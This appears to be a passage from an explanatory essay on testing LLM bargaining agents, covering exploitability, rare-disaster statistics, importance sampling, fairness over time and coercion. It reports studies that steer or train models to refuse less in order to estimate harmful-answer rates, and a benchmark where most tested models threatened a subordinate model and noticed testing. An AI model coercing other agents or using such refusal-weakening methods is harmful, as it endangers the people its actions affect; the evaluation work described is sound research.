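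In a 2025 workshop paper, OpenAI's o3-mini and GPT-4o had the best combination of welfare and fairness and were also the least exploitable. Firms choosing from the models tested therefore didn't have to trade good outcomes for both sides against resistance to exploitation. All of these models now have successors, so the method is of more lasting interest than the ranking.

A simple strategy called Tough, which negotiates rigidly, exposed systematic weaknesses in the Gemini and Claude models. A rigid partner can hurt an agent by getting it to give in too easily, as the hardliner does to the accommodator, or by deadlocking with it. A deadlock may not be the agent's fault, and you can't tell from the payoff alone which of the two happened. Smithline and colleagues also varied how much strategic advice they put in the prompts and found that more guidance reduced blatant mistakes, so a model's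 results depend partly on its prompt.

Each pairing has a limited number of talks, so the estimated payoffs contain errors, and a small error can change the equilibrium. Smithline and colleagues address this by bootstrapping, which means repeatedly resampling their data and checking how much the results vary. This shows how uncertain the scores are for this pool, but it does not cover agents outside the pool, which may be the ones that expose a weakness, as o3 did with GPT-4.1.

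### Searching for a partner that can exploit the agent

A more direct approach is to train a partner against the agent being tested. The tester freezes the agent and has a learner bargain with it many times, rewarding the learner only for its own payoff. The learner's strategy should then move towards a best response to the agent.

In *Multi-issue Bargaining with Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Chang (2020) trained two neural networks, one to make offers and one to decide when to accept, against time-based programs. These are among the simplest negotiating programs, and they lower their demands on a fixed schedule whatever the other side does. Together, the networks learned to exploit them.

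The best response to such a program depends mostly on when to accept. Suppose a program divides 10 with a partner by demanding 9 in the first round, 8 in the second and so on down to 1 in the ninth. Without discounting, the partner should wait until the ninth round and take 9. With a discount factor of 0.7, it should accept in the third round, when its share of 3 is worth 3 × 0.7² = 1.47, more than its share would be worth in any other round. The program's 7 is then worth 3.43. An agent that is easily exploited in a test without discounting may therefore be fairly safe when its partners discount later payoffs.

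Programs that respond to their partners are harder to exploit. Chang also trained networks against tit-for-tat negotiators, which concede in proportion to what their partners concede. The networks sometimes learned to cooperate and reached fairer deals, in some cases by using threats that a rational party would not carry out.

Training a partner against an agent gives only a lower bound on what a best response would gain. If the learner gains 3 by switching from its original strategy, the best response gains at least 3. If it gains nothing, the agent may be safe or the learner may have missed its weakness. In the demand game, a search that tried only demands from 1 to 5 would find no way to exploit the accommodator. Finding weaknesses in language models is much harder, because a partner can say anything in any round and the learner may never come up with the argument that works.

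There is no such bound on the agent's own payoff. A poor learner facing the hardliner may keep demanding 5 and leave both sides with nothing, while a perfect one would demand 1 and let the hardliner have 9. So if an agent does badly against a trained partner, the tester should check the partner's payoff too. If both did badly, the search has found a deadlock rather than a way to exploit the agent.

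The larger of the two Qwen3 sellers trained against GPT-4.1 shows how loose the lower bound can be. Its reward depended partly on its share of the surplus, so its training was in part a search for GPT-4.1's weaknesses as a buyer. It ended up with only 40% of the available surplus, whereas five language models with no special training against GPT-4.1 took about 62% on average when selling to it in the 15,000-talk tournament.

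It therefore helps to combine a trained partner with a varied pool and report the largest gain any of them achieved. The same reasoning gives a lower bound on regret. In the Bargaining Table game, the greedy program earned 37.5 against the students' recorded choices and the language model earned 29.1, so the model's regret was at least 8.4. Recorded partners are convenient here because every agent faces the same choices, but they can't adapt, so testing against them can't measure how an agent would fare once people had learned its habits.

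Stronger language models can also serve as partners, since *Scaling Laws for Strategic Interactions* found that they tend to take more from weaker models. A partner that specialises in one agent might take even more, because the stronger models' objective was to do well in general.

If a tester tries 50 partners in 20 talks each, the partner with the largest gain probably got it partly by luck. The tester should therefore pick the most successful partner from one set of talks and measure its gain in a new set. Otherwise the "lower bound" may be higher than the true value.

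## Why can an average hide a rare disaster?

Pairs A and C have the same average joint payoff, 8 out of a possible 10, although pair A loses 2 in every talk and pair C loses 200 in one talk out of 100. The average loss is how often a loss occurs times how large it is, and 100% × 2 equals 1% × 200. A loss of 20,000 in one talk out of 10,000 would also give an average payoff of 8, even if it bankrupted both clients.

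So the average would hide pair C's disaster even if the tester knew the exact frequency of every outcome. In a real test, the average may also hide a disaster because the test is too short to include one or because the scoring has no payoff low enough to represent it.

### Tests that are too short

Suppose each talk has a 1% chance of a breakdown that costs 200, independently of the other talks. The chance that 100 talks include no breakdown is 0.99^100, or about 37%.

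| Breakdowns in 100 talks | Probability | Average joint payoff in the test |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 37% | 10 |
| 1 | 37% | 8 |
| 2 | 18% | 6 |
| 3 or more | 8% | 4 or less |

If many testers each ran 100 talks with these agents, more than a third would report an average payoff of 10, and about a quarter would report 6 or less. The first group couldn't detect the risk from the usual margin of error, which depends on how much the observed payoffs vary, because their payoffs would all be 10.

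A tester who has seen no breakdowns in n talks can still put a limit on how common they are. The 95% upper limit is the breakdown rate p at which n talks have only a 5% chance of producing none, so (1 − p)^n = 0.05. The natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3, and for small p the natural logarithm of 1 − p is about −p, which gives p ≈ 3/n, known as the rule of three.

After 300 clean talks, the disaster rate could therefore still be 1%. At a loss of 200 per disaster, that would lower the average by 2 per talk, so 300 clean talks can't rule out a true average of 8. To bring the possible loss down to 0.1 per talk, the tester needs 3 × 200/0.1 = 6,000 clean talks. The number of talks needed grows with the size of the loss. A clean test can't show how large that loss would be, so the tester has to work out from the rules how much damage the parties could do.

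One breakdown in 100 talks still leaves the breakdown rate uncertain. The 95% interval runs from about 0.03% to 5.4%, so the cost could be anywhere from 0.05 to 11 per talk.

### Talks that fail together

The rule of three assumes that the talks are independent, which is doubtful when copies of one model bargain with each other. If one copy answers a certain phrase with a threat, the other probably would too, and both will do so in the next talk where it comes up.

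Suppose a tester runs 30 talks in each of ten scenarios, and the scenario alone decides whether the agents fight. The 300 talks then amount to ten observations. If no talk ends in a fight, up to 26% of scenarios could still lead to one, since 0.74^10 is about 0.05. When the scenario matters less, a rough correction is to divide the number of talks by 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where m is the number of talks per scenario and ρ is the correlation between their outcomes. With a correlation of only 0.1, the 300 talks count as 77, and the upper limit on the fight rate is about 4% instead of 1%.

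Studies of other rare failures suggest that such clustering is common. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) studied how often particular queries lead language models to give dangerous information or choose harmful actions. They note that much of the risk often comes from the few queries most likely to cause failure.

Small changes in wording can greatly change the risk of a harmful answer. Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, had another model rephrase harmful requests without trying to trick the model under test. For one request, the estimated chance that Qwen2.5-7B would give a harmful answer was 0.02% with the original wording and 45% with the worst of 25 rewrites. Testing the original wording ten thousand times would have given a fairly good estimate of its risk but missed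 the much higher risk from that rewrite.

With a budget of 300 talks, it is therefore usually better to run 300 different scenarios once each than ten scenarios 30 times.

### Games with no payoff below zero

In many bargaining tests, including the demand game and Bach or Stravinsky, the worst possible payoff is zero. This was also true of the supply-contract talks that Liang and Xu ran, except when an agent signed a loss-making contract. Agents in these games can waste the whole surplus but can't carry out a threat.

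If a tester recorded pair C's disaster as (0, 0), the pair would rank well ahead of pairs A and B, as it does under a welfare score with a cut-off at zero. Longer tests wouldn't correct this. Deadweight loss includes the costs of conflict only if the payoffs do. A test that stops at the last message would also miss any damage the agents could do afterwards.

### Averaging the worst talks

The tail average, also called conditional value at risk or CVaR, is the mean payoff over the worst X% of talks, where X is stated. For the worst 5% of 100 talks, the tester averages the five lowest payoffs. Pair C's five lowest joint payoffs are −190 and four 10s, so its tail average is (−190 + 40)/5 = −30.

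| Pair | Mean | Tail average, worst 5% | Fifth-lowest payoff | Interquartile mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 8 | 8 | 8 | 8 |
| B | 8 | 0 | 0 | 10 |
| C | 8 | −30 | 10 | 10 |
| D | 10 | 10 | 10 | 10 |

The tail average is the only column with a different score for each pair. The fifth-lowest payoff, a simple version of what financial firms call value at risk, doesn't reflect pair C's disaster because it stays the same however low the four payoffs below it are.

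The result depends on the fraction of talks included in the tail. For pair C, the tail average is −190 over the worst 1% of talks, −10 over the worst 10% and 0 over the worst 20%. Pairs B and C tie at 20% and every larger fraction, because the tail then includes all the losses of both pairs, and each pair lost 200 in total. A small fraction is better at detecting rare disasters, but it requires more talks.

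Joint payoffs don't show how the parties divide the gains and losses, so it helps to also compute the tail average for each party. Over the worst 5% of talks, the average is −15 for each party in pair C, and 9 for one party and 1 for the other in pair D.

The tail average can't make up for missing payoffs. If the tester had recorded pair C's disaster as zero, its joint tail average would be 8, the same as pair A's.

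### Averages that drop the worst results

The interquartile mean, in the last column of the table, does the reverse. It drops the lowest and highest quarters of the results and averages the middle half. This removes all 20 of pair B's impasses and pair C's disaster, so both pairs get a perfect 10. Any type of failure that occurs in less than a quarter of the talks can disappear this way.

Reinforcement-learning researchers normally apply the interquartile mean to training runs, not to single episodes, and usually cite Agarwal and colleagues (2021), *Deep Reinforcement Learning at the Edge of the Statistical Precipice*. For example, *Stackelberg Coupling of Online Representation Learning and Reinforcement Learning* (2025) drops the best and worst quarter of independent runs and averages the rest. The reason, according to *Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents are not even close to Human Intelligence*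 (2025), is that a few exceptional results can inflate the mean and overstate how well an agent typically does.

That makes sense for comparing training methods. If every run produces agents like pair C, each run averages about 8 over enough talks, and the interquartile mean over runs is also about 8. But suppose nine runs average 10 and the tenth produces agents that fight so often that they average −10. The mean over runs is still 8, but the interquartile mean is 10. Someone who plans to deploy agents from a new run would want to know that one of the ten runs turned out this badly.

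### Is the tail too noisy to measure?

The tail average is noisy because it rests on very few talks. In a test of 100 talks, the worst 5% is five talks, and pair C's score depends on just one of them. If pair C's true breakdown rate is 1%, a new test of 100 talks would give a tail average of 10 in 37% of cases, −30 in another 37% and −70 in 18%. Across such tests, the tail average has a standard deviation of about 40, compared with 2 for the ordinary mean.

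But the mean is no more reliable than the tail average for telling pair C from a pair that never fails. Both scores depend only on how many breakdowns happened to occur. The mean looks more stable because its scale is smaller. Each breakdown lowers the mean by 2 and the tail average by 40, so the random variation and the gap between the two pairs are both 20 times as large in the tail average.

The objection is still a good reason to collect more evidence about the tail than ordinary talks provide. Researchers have developed several ways to do this for language models. They tested these methods on single answers, but the methods could also work for negotiations.

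### Looking for disasters on purpose

A tester can build scenarios that are likely to end badly, such as ones with an insulting partner or a threat that the agent can carry out. The partners in the previous section learned to maximise their own payoffs, but a tester looking for conflict outcomes would reward the partner for the joint damage instead.

A search for failures shows what a disaster looks like and how much it costs, but not how often it would happen. *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues, 2026) points out that a search shifts the test towards prompts that cause failures, so the failure rate it finds no longer reflects their probability in ordinary use. Jones and colleagues add that a search can find failures too rare to matter and miss others because it looked in the wrong place.

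If a search finds a fight that costs 200, its expected cost per negotiation is 2 if it happens in 1% of negotiations and 0.0002 if it happens in one in a million. A developer may want to fix the flaw in either case, but a client choosing between agents needs to know how often the fight happens.

### Making failures common, then correcting for it

Importance sampling can estimate the rate of rare failures. The tester runs an altered version of the agent that fails much more often, then gives each failure less weight to correct for the alteration. Suppose the original agent would fail by carrying out a threat in one negotiation out of 1,000, and the altered agent does so in half of its negotiations. If the alteration makes every kind of failure 500 times as likely, each failure gets a weight of 1/500. A thousand negotiations with the altered agent then include about 500 failures, whose weights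 add up to about one, which gives the correct rate of one in 1,000.

In practice the tester doesn't know the overall rates and calculates a separate weight for each transcript:

estimated rate = average of h(x) × p(x)/q(x) over the altered agent's transcripts

Here h(x) is 1 if transcript x ends in a fight and 0 otherwise, and p(x) and q(x) are the probabilities that the original and the altered agent, respectively, would produce x with the same partner. Replacing h(x) with the size of the loss gives the expected loss per talk. *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models* (2024) was an early application of this method to language models.

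Angell and colleagues used this method on harmful answers. They first gave five small models the same 313 harmful requests, without trying to trick them. For each request, they compared 10,000 randomly sampled answers with the single answer produced by always choosing the most likely next word or word fragment.

| Model | Requests with a harmful answer, one try | Requests with at least one harmful answer in 10,000 |
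|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 16.6% | 99.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1.6% | 74.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1.6% | 63.9% |
| Phi-4 | 1.0% | 27.1% |
| Olmo-3-7B | 0.3% | 17.9% |

The harmful answers counted in the last column may have been rare. A request with a 1 in 10,000 chance of a harmful answer would still produce at least one in 63% of such tests. The models' ranking also changed with more sampling. Llama-3.1-8B gave harmful answers to fewer requests than Qwen2.5-7B until the researchers had sampled about 1,000 answers per request, after which the order reversed. A short test could similarly mislead a client whose agent will go on to hold thousands of negotiations.

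They created the altered models by adding a vector to each model's internal activations, which made the model less likely to refuse. To keep each altered model similar to the original, they also mixed in the original's choices or switched back to the original after the first part of the answer. The resulting estimates matched those from plain sampling but needed 10 to 20 times fewer samples. About 500 were enough for probabilities around 1 in 10,000.

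Yang, Mittal and colleagues (2026), in *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment*, went further by training the altered model's weights, and estimated probabilities as low as one in a billion. For one family of events rarer than one in ten million, their method was on average over 800 times as efficient as plain sampling, even with training included. With 128 samples per estimate on the smaller of their two models, the error stayed within a factor of about 16 in 95% of repetitions, averaged over events of that rarity. That is accurate enough to distinguish a one-in-a-billion risk from a one-in-a-million risk. Both models were tiny by current standards, with about 120 million and 2.6 billion parameters.

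Importance sampling can fail if the altered agent fights for different reasons than the original does. Suppose the original fights only after a misunderstanding about a deadline, while the altered agent usually starts a fight over the first low offer. Most samples would then miss the kind of fight the original gets into, and the estimate would usually be too low. In the rare samples where the altered agent did fight after a misunderstanding about a deadline, the transcript would get an enormous weight and the estimate would jump.

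Negotiations make this harder because the weight is a product over every message the altered agent sends, so small differences multiply. The method also requires the probability of each message, which companies often don't reveal for their models.

Eshra and colleagues avoid this last problem by working in stages and looking only at prompts and responses. They run a set of random prompts, keep the most severe cases, generate similar prompts that are at least as severe, and repeat. If each stage keeps the worst tenth, three stages reach behaviour with a probability of 0.1³, or one in 1,000. They tested 12 models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, for answers that were far too long, and needed as few as 200 evaluations for an estimate. Their prompts came from an artificial distribution, so the probabilities can be used to compare models, but not to predict how often real users would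 see the behaviour.

This works only if there are intermediate levels of severity. Pair C's joint payoffs are either 10 or −190, with nothing in between to guide the search. The tester would need another measure of how close a talk came to disaster, such as the number of threats in the transcript.

### Extrapolating from the worst cases seen

Jones and colleagues estimate the risk in a large deployment from a much smaller test. They measure each query's probability of producing a bad answer, even when it is tiny, and convert each probability p to a score, −ln(−ln p). Among the highest scores, the logarithm of the share of queries above a given score tends to fall in a straight line as the score rises. They fit that line to the ten highest scores and extend it to estimate the worst query in a much larger set.

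When the method used 900 queries to predict the worst of 90,000, 86% of its misuse forecasts were within a factor of ten of the truth. Across all tests of this kind, it underestimated the risk 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler method that fitted a curve to all the queries instead of only the worst ones. Underestimates are the more dangerous mistake because they make an agent look safer than it is.

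For bargaining, the tester would use scenarios instead of queries and estimate the chance of a fight in each. A single negotiation per scenario that ends without a fight gives the tester nothing to extrapolate from. But if the agent must choose between carrying out a threat and dropping it, the tester may be able to read the probability of each choice from the model, even if the agent never chooses to fight during the test.

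The forecast assumes the agent will meet the same mix of scenarios after deployment, so it can't account for partners who study the agent and look for ways to provoke it.

### Fair totals with unfair turns

An average can also hide a long run of bad results for one party. Papadopoulos, Freire and colleagues (2026) studied this in *The Coordination Gap*, using a game where two to ten agents compete for a jar of honey. An agent that reaches the jar alone gets 100. If several but not all agents arrive together, each gets a small fixed amount, and if all arrive together, nobody gets anything. The agents can't talk, and the best they can do as a group is to take turns.

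A common score for such games is reward fairness, the lowest total payoff divided by the highest. In this study it includes only agents with a positive total, so an agent that never gets any honey is left out. The score also doesn't depend on when each agent wins. If agent 1 wins the first 50 rounds and agent 2 wins the next 50, reward fairness is a perfect 1, just as if they had alternated.

The researchers therefore looked at every run of n consecutive rounds, where n is the number of agents. Their main alternation score for each run is

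(number of different agents that reached the jar / total arrivals)² × a penalty for ties

Two agents that alternate perfectly score 1. If one instead wins the first 50 rounds and the other wins the next 50, 98 of the 99 overlapping two-round stretches have only one winner. Each of those stretches scores (1/2)² = 0.25, and the average over all 99 is 0.26.

Five agents trained with Q-learning, a basic form of reinforcement learning, had a reward fairness of 0.962, which looks excellent, but their alternation score was 0.062, compared with 0.243 for agents that moved at random. Across the group sizes, the learned agents' alternation scores were 34% to 74% below those of random play. On another measure, which counts only rounds with a single winner, they scored up to 92% below random play. Two agents moving at random reached 0.972 on a similar fairness ratio based on wins, so a high ratio is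 little evidence of coordination.

Q-learning is an old method, and these results don't show that current language models would do as badly. A low alternation score may not matter to parties who can wait, but a small firm that earns nothing for 50 talks in a row may go out of business before its turn comes, even if the average over 100 talks would have been fair. No payoff in the honey game is below zero, so this harm comes entirely from the order of ordinary results. A tester can look for it by averaging each party's payoff over every stretch of, say, 20 consecutive talks and reporting the lowest average.

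### Threats that nobody has to carry out

The threat of a disaster can also affect the results, even if the disaster never happens. *Can Standard MARL Metrics Distinguish Communicative from Strategic Action?*, presented at the machine-learning conference ICML in 2026, describes a simple foraging game for reinforcement learners in which one agent, the "Tyrant", can penalise the others at will. The group settles into behaviour that earns high rewards, and it looks almost the same as a group of equals on standard measures. To tell the two groups apart, the paper proposes a coercion index that tracks how the other agents give way to credible threats.

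Pair D could be such a case. Its 100 deals at (9, 1) would look the same if party 1 had threatened every time to impose an outcome of (−95, −95) and party 2 had always given in. The mean and the tail average of the joint payoff would both be a perfect 10. If party 2 refused once in 100 talks and party 1 carried out its threat, the average joint payoff would drop to 8, as in pair C.

One way to check is to repeat the talks without party 1's power to do harm. If the split moves from (9, 1) to (5, 5), party 1 got 4 of its 9 points from the threat. If it stays at (9, 1), the uneven split has another cause, such as party 2 being a weak negotiator.

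With language models, a tester can also look for threats in the messages. *Coercion and deception in AI to AI management* presents a benchmark in which one model manages another that refuses to do a task. Anthropic's models did not escalate to threats, but all the other companies' models tested did. Coercion was more common when the prompt described the two models as manager and subordinate than as peers, so the results may not carry over to bargaining between equals. The manager framing also made the models more likely to notice they were being tested, which makes it harder to estimate how often they would threaten each other outside a test.
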